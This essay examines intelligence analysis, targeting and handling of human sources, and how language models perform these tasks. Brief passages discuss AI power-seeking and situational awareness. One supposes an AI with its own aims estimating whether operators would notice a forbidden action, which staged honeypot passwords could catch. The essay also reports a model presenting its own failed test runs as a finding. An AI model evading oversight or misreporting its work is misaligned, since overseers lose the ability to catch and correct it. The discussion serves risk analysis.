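# AI and the Work of Intelligence Officers: Analysis, Targeting and the Handling of Human Sources

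## What intelligence officers do and why their jobs bear on AI risk

Intelligence officers work for governments, finding out what foreign states, armed groups and criminal networks can do and intend to do. Their targets usually want to keep this secret. The officers report what they learn to decision-makers, who, as Martin (a counterintelligence analyst's pen name) describes it in *AI and Expertise*, delegate their senses and some of their reasoning to a service that can go where they cannot. To tell a foreign minister what a rival cabinet discussed, for example, a service can recruit someone who attends its meetings or intercept the phone calls afterwards.

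Most of the job descriptions below come from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), because it advertises these posts openly and describes the duties in some detail. Other services divide the work differently, but someone has to do each part of it.

CIA staff were worrying about Soviet advances in artificial intelligence in 1964, as Mulligan recounts in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher who used to recruit and run spies for the CIA, thinks AI is already changing that side of the work, although most writing on AI and intelligence concerns analysis. Intelligence work also interests people who study the risks of advanced AI, some of whom fear that AI systems with aims of their own could gain power over humans. Such a system could use an intelligence officer's skills in modelling opponents, working out who matters and getting people to act in secret.

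### One question on its way through a service

Tarvia, an invented country, mines most of the world's supply of a metal used in batteries. A trade official in Washington wants to know whether Tarvia's government will stop exporting the metal before winter.

The question goes to an all-source analyst, who judges questions about an adversary by weighing every kind of available information together. A recruitment brochure, CIA's *Directorate of Analysis (DA)*, describes the job as assessing what is happening, why, what might come next and what it means for US interests. The analysts' readers include the US president, cabinet members, Congress and the military, but analysts do not make policy themselves. Among the specialists, leadership analysts study foreign leaders and people rising to power, while political analysts forecast developments and warn of change. The Tarvia analyst has satellite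 photographs of full warehouses at the main port, an angry speech by Tarvia's president, and a cable from six years ago, when the government made the same threat and then backed down. The full warehouses could mean that an export ban is coming or that demand has slumped.

An open-source analyst can help choose between those two explanations. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence from information that anyone can lawfully read or buy. The nearest CIA title is "Open Source Collection Specialist". The CIA's vacancy notice for that post (CIA, 2024) lists newspapers and broadcasts, the internet, specialist journals, conference proceedings and geospatial data as sources. The specialist looks for public information that fills gaps in what the service knows, and helps choose or build the tools for finding it. For Tarvia, the trade press shows that foreign demand is steady, which weakens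 the slump explanation. The official gazette shows that a new committee controls export permits, but the committee's decisions are not public.

Targeting officers identify people who have the information the service needs. More broadly, targeting means selecting people, groups or sites for further action, which may be an approach, surveillance or a military strike. The CIA (2025) offered $72,254 to $109,975 a year for someone to identify the people, relationships and organisations with access to the information it wants, and to find openings for disrupting terrorist attacks, arms deals and drug networks. Much of this is desk work. Many targeting officers spend most of their careers around Washington, and the post involves travel up to a quarter of the time.

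Some targeters work mainly from public data, so their work is close to open-source analysis. The National Counterterrorism Center expects its open-source targeter to keep detailed profiles of people and their networks and to assemble "target packages". In CIA's *Open Source Targeter* (2024), the purpose of the research is to generate leads for operations. A targeter may read the same web pages as an open-source analyst, but produces a name for somebody to act on rather than analysis for a reader to consider. In the Tarvian case, the name is that of an economist who prepares the committee's papers.

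Case officers then do the secret part of collecting human intelligence (HUMINT), which is information from people. They recruit and direct sources, people who agree to pass information or perform tasks in secret. (Sources are also called "assets" or "agents", but here "agent" always means software.) In its vacancy notice, the CIA asks for people who can build relationships on rapport and trust and can judge character and motivation, and it sends them abroad for years at a time. According to Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, any officer asked about the mission would probably answer "to recruit spies to steal secrets and conduct covert action", and that has hardly changed since 1942.

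Suppose a case officer gets to know the economist over most of a year, and the economist agrees to help. The economist reports that the committee will announce a ban and then quietly exempt almost every buyer. A year is far too long for a question with a winter deadline, so a real service would more likely ask someone it had recruited long before. This is why services try to recruit people with access before they know exactly what they will want to ask.

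A collection manager works between the analyst and the case officer. The CIA, which calls this job "Collection Management Officer", describes it as running a two-way dialogue between the users of intelligence and its Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs spies. The collection manager turns a gap in the analyst's knowledge into a question that an officer in the field can ask, then checks whether the answer is timely, accurate and clear, and removes whatever would identify the source. The Tarvia analyst never learns the economist's name, but reads in the report that the source has direct access to the committee's papers and a short record of reporting.

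That connection often works badly. Mulligan writes that case officers need no prompting to report news about terrorism or the Chinese military, and that headquarters can send requests to the field for obscure subjects. But an officer who comes across valuable technical information that nobody has requested will probably not recognise its value, and so will not report it. Mulligan's main example is information about AI itself.

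Finally, the analyst writes in the assessment that Tarvia will probably announce a ban but probably not enforce it. The prediction about enforcement relies heavily on one new source. The trade official reads the assessment and asks which buyers will not get an exemption.

The Tarvian case leaves out language officers, paramilitary officers, and the staff operations officers who plan and oversee operations, all of whom CIA's *Careers in the Directorate of Operations (DO)* (2026) describes. The five jobs it includes matter most here because together they cover judging an adversary, finding individuals and directing people.

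### The intelligence cycle and the recruitment cycle

Textbooks describe the process of turning a question into a report as the intelligence cycle, which usually has five stages. In direction, decision-makers and managers decide what the service should find out. Collection gathers raw material from satellites, intercepts, public records and human sources. Processing makes the material usable by translating, decrypting, sorting and labelling it. In analysis, analysts assess the material and reach a judgement. Dissemination delivers that judgement to the people who need it, and their next questions start the cycle again.

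The drawing simplifies how the work is done. The Tarvia analyst formed a view, found a gap in it and went back for more collection twice before writing anything, and the collection manager worked on direction and dissemination in the same week. The drawing is still useful for seeing where an AI system would fit. A program that translates intercepted calls does processing. One that recommends whom to approach falls somewhere between analysis and the next round of collection, and its mistakes affect a particular person.

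The recruitment cycle is a smaller loop inside collection. The CIA's notice for case officers names five stages, and published accounts usually add a sixth for the end of the relationship:

- Spotting: noticing a person who has, or could get, access to information the service wants.
- Assessing: judging whether that person would be useful and reliable, and might agree.
- Developing: building a relationship with the person over time.
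- Recruiting: asking for a secret working relationship and getting agreement to it.
- Handling: directing the source, receiving and checking the reports, and looking after the source's safety.
- Ending contact: closing the relationship, for instance because the source has lost access or has turned out to be inventing things.

These stages call for different abilities. Spotting overlaps almost entirely with targeting, and a person can do much of it from a screen. Developing depends on how the potential source feels over months. An AI system could therefore be very good at spotting but poor at developing, so anyone who claims that AI "can recruit spies" needs to say which stage they mean. People's reasons for agreeing to become sources also vary a lot.

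### Which of these jobs the statistics count

O*NET, the US government's public database of occupations, is an obvious place to start when assessing whether AI can do a job, because it breaks each occupation down into tasks and skills. Its entry for intelligence work, O*NET OnLine's *Intelligence Analysts*, is mostly about policing. The sample job titles include "Crime Analyst" and "Criminal Intelligence Specialist", but not case officer, targeting officer or collection manager. The tasks include linking suspects to criminal organisations, plotting phone records and studying gangs, money laundering and car theft rings. A few are closer to espionage, such as interviewing or interrogating witnesses and suspects to collect human intelligence, or preparing plans to intercept foreign communications.

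Intelligence analysts share an occupational code with detectives, and O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives only a combined figure for "Detectives and Criminal Investigators": 117,900 people in 2024. Nobody can work out from this how many are analysts, let alone how many are officers who handle spies.

Secrecy accounts for much of the rest of the gap. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the central records on federal civilian staff, and OPM's *Data Sources* lists the employers those records leave out, including the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the standard US figures on jobs and wages. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* says it takes its count of the federal executive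 branch from OPM, the postal service and one public power company, so its figures omit those agencies too. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note* adds that the figures leave out military-specific occupations, so some uniformed intelligence staff are presumably missing as well. The monthly payroll count also excludes the staff of the CIA and three other intelligence agencies, according to the notes to FRED's *All Employees, Government-All Employees, State Government-All Employees, Federal*.

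Crime analysts in police departments are therefore fairly visible in public data, while national all-source analysts, targeting officers, collection managers and case officers barely appear. The vacancy notices are the best public evidence of what the national officers do. However, recruiters write them to attract applicants, so they mention rapport and trust but not the tedium or failed approaches.

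This matters for anyone who measures AI against the labour market. An evaluator who tested a model on each occupation in the official list would cover crime analysis but probably miss the case officer's job, and so would not learn how well the model can do it.

### Strategic awareness and situational awareness

The best-known attempt to identify the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous in this way is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report's argument is about systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. They plan, meaning that they choose and carry out actions in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness.

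Carlsmith's examples of the powerful tasks are scientific research, engineering, hacking, strategy (in business, war and politics), and persuading or manipulating people. He does not list espionage, but two of the five are close to what intelligence officers do. All-source analysts inform political and military strategy, and case officers persuade people for a living.

On Carlsmith's definition, a planning system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with can represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world. In practice, this requires a working model of what the surrounding actors want and can do, since the effects of a grab for power depend on how others respond. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to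 more computing power", or what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and whether it uses the same models when it makes plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, fails this test because it models only the game.

The requirement about plans separates an AI analyst from an AI schemer. Carlsmith excludes a system that merely writes out a plan on request, without using it to choose actions that serve its own objectives. An all-source analyst builds this sort of picture, of who wants what and who could stop whom, but for somebody else's decision. A model that produced a superb assessment of Tarvia would have much of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, but might still not count as strategically aware. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because anyone who turned such a model into a planning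 system, by giving it goals and tools, would not have to teach it politics again.

Situational awareness is narrower than strategic awareness and means an AI's knowledge of its own circumstances. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets it beside Carlsmith's strategic awareness when comparing the two arguments, and describes it as a system being aware that it is an AI, and whether it is in training or in use. The two kinds of awareness overlap, because a system can hardly predict what would happen if it resisted shutdown without some idea of what it is. But a model can have one without the other. It might forecast the Tarvian committee's next move very well with no idea whether the question came from a ministry or from a researcher's test set, or it might spot the test at once and understand nothing about Tarvia. Case officers need to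 know both about the target and about who might be watching them, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other.

### Capability, access and intent

People often define general AI by the work it can do. Carlsmith prefers to define "human-level AI" as unaided machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, while looser definitions require only that AI can do most paid work. Governments pay people to model opponents, direct others in secret, and find leverage, meaning something that gives one party power over another's choice, such as a need, a secret or a threat. If general AI is AI that can do most paid work, does it include these abilities?

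The definition alone does not settle whether intelligence officers are covered, because "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a small, secret occupation with a lot of face-to-face contact could plausibly be one. The CIA warns applicants that some officers will have to drive at night and cross rough ground. A definition limited to desk work would cover the analyst's job and most of the targeting officer's, but not any part of the case officer's that has to happen in person. However, the skills involved are common in other jobs. O*NET lists persuasion, negotiation and social perceptiveness among the skills of a crime analyst, and sales staff and journalists need them too. It would be a little surprising if an AI could do all of those jobs well but had no talent for intelligence work. Whether that talent would amount to an ability to take power is a further and much more contested question.

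Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating capability, access and intent as one question. Capability is whether a system can do a task when it has everything the task requires. Access is whether it has those things, such as files, tools, money, a way to reach people and permission to act. Intent is whether it has aims of its own that the task would serve. A skilled analyst with no clearance has capability without access. A case officer's access comes mostly from the intelligence service, which provides a budget, cover arrangements and files, and a chatbot does not gain these by becoming more persuasive. Intent can also come from a government or a criminal using an AI that has no aims of its own.

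Carlsmith makes a similar distinction when discussing how to keep AI systems from seeking power, treating control of a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances separately. A piece of evidence usually bears on only one of the three. A high score on a forecasting test is evidence of capability, and a defence ministry's contract grants access, but neither is much evidence of intent. A model that schemes clumsily in a laboratory may have shown some intent but, if anything, a lack of capability. The discussion below treats the three separately, although they affect one another. For example, a system with years of access to real case files would probably get better at the work.

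## Assessing an adversary from many sources

All-source analysts follow roughly the same procedure whatever the question. They define the question, gather and grade reports, list possible explanations, weigh the evidence for and against each, state how likely each one is, and pass the result to reviewers. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this work. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, covers every analytic product those agencies write.

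Language models can now attempt each of these steps and do some of them well. But in recent tests they have given a lot of weight to false evidence that looks rigorous, which is a serious weakness in a field where opponents plant false evidence.

### Fixing the question and grading the reports

Suppose that, a year after the export dispute, Tarvia moves an army division towards the border of a smaller neighbour. "What is Tarvia up to?" is too vague a question, because almost any outcome would fit almost any answer. An analyst might narrow it to "Will Tarvia's army cross the border within sixty days?", which anyone can check after sixty days. But Tarvia could get what it wants just by looking threatening, and a minister who had asked only about an invasion might not hear about that.

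The analyst then gathers what the service already holds and works with collectors to fill the gaps. ODNI wants analysts to draw on all the relevant information available, but the number of reports can mislead. If three newspapers and an embassy cable repeat one general's remark at a dinner, the analyst has only one source.

Each report gets two grades, one for the source and one for the content. In NATO's version, the source's reliability is graded from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. Analysts keep the grades apart because an official who has been right for ten years may pass on gossip, and a habitual liar may hand over a genuine railway timetable. A combined grade of "medium" would not show which of these had happened. ODNI's list of factors to consider includes the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance of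 denial (hiding the truth) or deception (planting something false).

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

An analyst who already suspects an attack will find plenty of evidence for one, such as troops near a border, even if that evidence fits a bluff just as well. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, designed a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counteract it.

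The analyst first lists every hypothesis worth considering and all the relevant evidence, then draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. In each cell, the analyst marks whether the item is consistent with the hypothesis. The analyst sets aside items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they lack "diagnosticity", the power to distinguish between hypotheses. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

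American and British government handbooks recommend ACH, although few researchers had tested it properly. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a controlled experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day course in ACH and gave the others no particular technique. All the analysts then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%). They also had twelve facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew what percentage of each tribe each fact would fit. According to probability theory, the right answer was the tribe with 30% of the population. The man had a 46% chance of belonging to it, compared with 31% for the largest tribe.

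Of the analysts trained in ACH, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the untrained analysts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The training did change how the analysts worked. Eighty per cent of the ACH group gave some consideration to how well each fact distinguished the tribes, compared with 32% of the untrained group, and 60% checked how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions, compared with 4%. But only 12% of the ACH group used the information on how common each tribe was, compared with 52% of the untrained group. ACH has no step for using these base rates, so the training may have taught people to ignore them.

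Most of the trained analysts did not follow the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as Heuer's rule requires, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence. So the experiment is better evidence of what happens when a service teaches ACH than of how the technique would perform if analysts followed it exactly.

The analysts were also young, with 14 months' experience on average, and the puzzle was much tidier than real work. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do even worse on messy problems, which seems plausible for weighing evidence. However, the puzzle supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not test whether ACH makes analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which is perhaps the best reason to use it. The puzzle's facts were also perfectly accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of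 probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests of ACH generally used accurate facts too, and set up an experiment in which both the sources and their information varied in quality.

### A worked example, and how deception spoils it

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, does include base rates. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if Tarvia will attack ÷ chance of seeing it if Tarvia is bluffing)

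Suppose that an attack and a bluff are the only possibilities, and that the analyst starts by putting the chance of an attack at 20%. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. (All the numbers here are invented.)

Tarvia now holds a large troop exercise. The analyst thinks this would be 90% likely before an attack and 60% likely during a bluff, so the ratio is 1.5 and the odds rise to 0.375, which is a 27% chance of attack. Then satellite photographs show field hospitals near the border. Hospitals would be 50% likely before an attack but only 5% likely during a bluff, since they are expensive and unnecessary for a bluff. The ratio is 10, the odds rise to 3.75, and the chance of an attack is 3.75 ÷ 4.75, or about 79%.

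An attack was more likely to be preceded by an exercise than by new field hospitals, but the hospitals were much better evidence because Tarvia would rarely build them unless it planned to attack. If the analyst had ignored the starting estimate and treated the two explanations as equally likely, the same evidence would have given a 94% probability of an attack. The calculation also assumes that the exercise and the hospitals are separate clues. If Tarvia's army takes field hospitals on every large exercise, the analyst has counted part of the evidence twice.

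Now suppose Tarvia's generals know that foreign analysts look for field hospitals. They might put some up to make the bluff convincing. If the analyst thinks hospitals would be 40% likely during a bluff, the ratio falls from 10 to 1.25 and the chance of an attack falls to about 32%. Even if the analyst is unsure, and thinks 5% and 40% are equally likely to be the right figure, the chance of an attack falls to about 45%.

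The photographs are equally sharp in all three cases, and the satellite is equally reliable. The difference comes entirely from one guess about what the generals know and what they would do about it. The analyst can't look that guess up in a table of past cases, and a competent opponent will try to make it wrong. More evidence of the same kind may not help, because generals who would fake a hospital might also fake a fuel depot. But an analyst who dismisses every warning as a trick will miss the real attack. The most useful evidence is something the opponent would have to sacrifice a lot to fake, or doesn't know anyone can see.

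An AI system with aims of its own would face the same difficulty. If it tried to predict whether its operators would notice a forbidden action, much of its evidence would come from the operators, who could stage it. For instance, they could leave a fake password where only a misbehaving system would use it, and the system could mistake the password for a real one even if its calculations were correct.

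### Stating likelihood and confidence

Analysts usually report probabilities in words, and readers can take the same word to mean very different things. ODNI therefore attaches percentages to two sets of terms, and strongly encourages analysts to pick one set and keep to it:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
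| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

On this scale, the Tarvian attack is "likely" if the analyst trusts the hospitals and "unlikely" if Tarvia could well have faked them.

Analysts state their confidence in a judgement separately from the likelihood of the event. Confidence depends on how much evidence there is, how reliable it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could confuse them. For Tarvia, the analyst might write, "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on whether Tarvia staged the field hospitals." The minister then knows that one good new report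 could reverse the judgement.

The October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the flawed analysis that preceded the Iraq War, used confidence language that nobody had explained, according to a research note by the National Intelligence University, which teaches intelligence staff. In 2004, partly in response, Congress required reviews of how well intelligence products express uncertainty. Practice still seems to lag behind the rules. In The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, a former practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and says that analysts tend to write "likely" or "unlikely" without percentages in mind. Both words are in the directive's table, but a reader can't assume that the writer meant the percentages listed there.

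### How reviewers judge finished analysis

ODNI has an ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. It also requires every agency to run a regular review of its products. Reviewers use five standards: analysis should be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources, and sound in its tradecraft. The last has nine parts, including describing sources properly, separating facts from assumptions, considering alternatives and explaining any change from earlier judgements. Only one of the nine is about accuracy. Reviewers often can't know for years, if ever, whether a judgement was right, so they mostly assess how well the analyst argued for it.

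ODNI has turned the standards into a rating scale for products. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) raises problems with the method, including whether it is reliable (whether different raters would give the same report the same score) and whether it is valid (whether a better score means better analysis). If it isn't valid, agencies could spend years improving their scores without improving their judgements.

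In February 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised. The CIA (2026) said they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out from hundreds of reports written over the previous decade, and an internal review led by the agency's deputy director agreed. Ratcliffe released redacted versions of three, which covered women's role in white violent extremism, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and how contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development.

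The announcement gives the verdict on these reports but not the reasoning, so outsiders have to work out from the redacted texts what was wrong with each. It alleges bias but doesn't claim that any particular prediction failed. The president appoints both the board's members and the CIA director, so political appointees decided which analysis was too political. They may still have been right, in which case the CIA's ordinary reviewers had let biased reports through, including one that stood for eleven years. If they were wrong, the later review was itself the political interference that the standards are meant to prevent.

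### How well language models do the same work

Some of the relevant experiments used models that are now at least a generation old, and few used real intelligence questions, but together they cover most of the analyst's procedure.

Models have difficulty judging a text's content separately from its source. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models rated how far they agreed with short texts, sometimes with no author named and sometimes with a true or false attribution. The ratings for the same text changed with the named source. A content grade that depends on the named source can't serve as a separate check on that source, even though a human reader might reasonably trust an expert more on a question of fact.

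Judging the source itself may be easier when the source is famous. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) examines how models rate the reliability of 2,302 news outlets, a job that organisations such as NewsGuard already do with human experts. A model's training data may include a great deal about a national newspaper, but it will include nothing about an economist in Tarvia who began talking to a case officer last spring.

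Models are much better at proposing explanations. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used AI to rebuild the evidence from 988 expert documents, such as research papers, company filings and accident reports, without the conclusions. Fifteen models then suggested hypotheses worth investigating, and another model compared their answers in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all ranked above a reference set of hypotheses drawn from the experts' documents. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the comparisons produced nearly the same ranking of models, although they agreed with the AI judge much less on biomedical cases.

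This is impressive, but it doesn't mean that the models beat human experts at the task, because an AI system had extracted the reference hypotheses from documents that people wrote for other purposes. On safety investigations, which are probably the closest of the six subjects to intelligence work, only Sonnet 4.6 ranked above the reference. The cases also involved no opponent trying to mislead the investigator.

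Zhong and colleagues also gave the models twelve structured techniques, including ACH, from a handbook Heuer co-wrote. The weakest model, Kimi K2.5, gained 88 points on the researchers' rating scale, while Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. Models lost points partly because following the procedure sometimes led them to drop hypotheses. As with the British analysts, structured techniques did not reliably improve the analysis.

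The most worrying results for intelligence work concern planted falsehoods. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source gave a very different figure from the others. Sometimes it described a sensible method with valid statistics, and sometimes the same method with statistics that could not be true, such as a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 customers. The researchers measured how far each model moved towards this source:

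pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (odd source's figure − average of the other sources)

A pull of 0 means the model ignored the odd source, and 1 means it adopted that source's figure. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the odd source put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the odd source's tiny margin of error was suspicious, but it then estimated 52–55%, a pull of more than 0.8.

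Across all the models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased its influence on their estimates by about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. The models' inability to spot the flaws explains only part of this. When the researchers showed the retention claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, every model found the flaw at least 95% of the time, though every model found the flaw in the marketing example less than a quarter of the time. Unlike a method backed by impossible statistics, one described in jargon from the wrong field had little effect on the models' estimates.

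Warning the models to think critically made almost no difference. A checklist that named the exact statistical errors reduced some models' trust in the false figures, but also in the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, though the term fits GPT-5.4 less well. With the checklist, its pull towards false statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while its pull towards valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. However, whoever writes such a checklist has to know in advance which errors the forger will make.

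The finding comes from a workplace chat, so it may not apply exactly to secret reports. But a fabricator, a source who invents information (usually for money), has good reason to supply precise, professional-looking detail, and so does a government running a deception. An opponent who knew which model an intelligence service used could also practise on a copy of it.

Pressure from an agency's own side can also sway a model's conclusions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen, 2026) gave fourteen models invented data about the effects of hospital mergers, with a known right answer, and then added irrelevant hints about which result somebody wanted. The models most likely to be right without the hints were often among the most likely to change their conclusions because of them. An agency that chose its model by its score on a neutral test could therefore end up with one that slants its assessments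 toward what ministers want to hear, as the CIA accused its own analysts of doing.

### Producing a finished assessment

A service needs a report that someone can rely on, and producing one is harder than doing any single step well. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models of the time on 350 full-length reports about hackers and their methods, and found the models inconsistent and overconfident. Later models have improved a lot, but they still do individual steps better than they produce reliable reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an evaluation in which models could sort material and carry out searches but could not write acceptable reports on who was behind a complex attack. The survey also criticizes most research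 in the area for treating drafted reports as if they were verified.

Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only emerge from combining several sources. Claude Fable 5, the best model on that benchmark, fully solved 3% of the tasks. Combining sources is most of what an all-source analyst does, and a busy manager might well approve a polished report that misses such details.

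The research group Epoch AI has tried giving models its own staff's work, which, like an analyst's, involves gathering context, running an investigation and deciding what matters. *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) reports that in the first round the leading models met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye, who wrote it, stress that this is still a failed task, because somebody has to find and repair the rest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An intelligence analyst would make a similar error by reporting that Tarvia's army had gone quiet when the radio receiver was broken.

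*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on the second round, which included newer models. None of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether an intelligence service could hand an analyst's job to a model. In the first round, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgement. For example, the models could suggest promising lines of research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

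*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related weakness in longer projects, where agents failed to change course. When criticized, they added caveats to their findings and carried on, although they still had hours and more than half their budget left. An analyst who starts out believing that Tarvia is bluffing needs to be able to abandon that view, not just add a caveat about the field hospitals.

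### The case for delegating anyway

In June 2026, *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's in-house journal, published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), which mostly warns about how AI affects the analysts who use it. AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong, and can push everyone towards the most common interpretation. Junior analysts may learn less if they talk to a model instead of a mentor, and an analyst short of time may accept a draft without checking it. Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, also states that AI cannot think, and mentions that chatbots deny being able to reason when asked. Those denials are weak evidence, but the warnings about analysts don't depend on them.

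The article makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. It recommends marking which parts of a product came from AI and recording the prompts, insisting on dissent and alternative analysis, using several models, training analysts in the technology's limits, and keeping logs so that reviewers can trace mistakes.

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the think tanks SCSP and ASPI, criticised managers in intelligence agencies for being too cautious with generative AI. It argued that they were banning it or confining it to chores such as summarising documents, and treating it as just another software tool when future systems would transform the whole business of intelligence.

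Martin argued in *Studies in Intelligence* in September 2026 that intelligence is already a form of delegation. If so, giving some of the work to a machine extends an arrangement that decision-makers accepted long ago, since a minister can't personally check most of what a human analyst writes either. The standard set by human analysts is also not very high. In the British experiment, about two-thirds of the analysts picked the wrong tribe, and many ignored numbers on the page in front of them. Software would apply the same scoring rule to every item and would not leave out the base rate. Dhami and colleagues suggest that decision-support tools could reduce inconsistency.

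There is a good case for having a model do the arithmetic and draft the first list of hypotheses, while a person looks for what the list has missed. Speed is also a benefit, since an assessment that arrives after the invasion is useless. The case is much weaker for having the model estimate how likely the generals were to fake a hospital, the guess that the conclusion in the Tarvian example depended on. Better forecasting might improve such guesses, but a model that gives weight to impossible statistics is a poor judge of whether somebody is trying to fool it.

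A service could reduce this weakness by having one model examine each report alone before another model sees them together, much as analysts grade reports before weighing them. In Pradhan and Goley's tests, however, models asked to review a single claim criticised every valid claim as well, so a person would have to separate the real problems from the false alarms. Using several models, as Pfaff recommends, would help only where they make different mistakes, and all six models in Pradhan and Goley's tests, from four developers, were misled by the false statistics.

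## Predicting what an opponent will do

The assessment of Tarvia's troops came to depend on a guess about what the generals would do if they knew foreign analysts were looking for field hospitals. Such guesses draw on three skills that are easy to confuse.

Forecasting is putting a probability on an event, such as Tarvia's army crossing the border within sixty days. A forecaster can do this fairly well without knowing much about Tarvia's president, because most military build-ups end without an invasion. Inference is working out what a particular person believes and wants. Strategy is choosing a move against an opponent who is trying to predict that move. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as excellent human forecasters, at least on the questions researchers use to compare them. The evidence on inference and strategy comes mostly from puzzles and games and is much harder to interpret.

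Inference gets difficult when beliefs are nested, meaning that one person has beliefs about another's beliefs. Suppose Tarvia's president is bluffing to get the neighbouring prime minister to give up a disputed port. If the president thinks the prime minister is frightened, the president will probably wait. If the president thinks the prime minister has seen through the bluff, waiting is pointless, and the president must back down or do something more alarming. The intention is the same in both cases, so an analyst who knew only that the president was bluffing could not predict the next move.

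### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the standard definition, in which the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

An analyst who gives a Tarvian export ban an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if Tarvia announces one, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

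Because the errors are squared, analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. An analyst who believes an event is 80% likely can expect to score 0.16 by saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), and a worse 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

A forecaster can score well without knowing anything about the events being predicted. If a tenth of the events on a list happen, someone who gives every event a 10% chance will score 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models' scores on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket with a base-rate forecast like this one.

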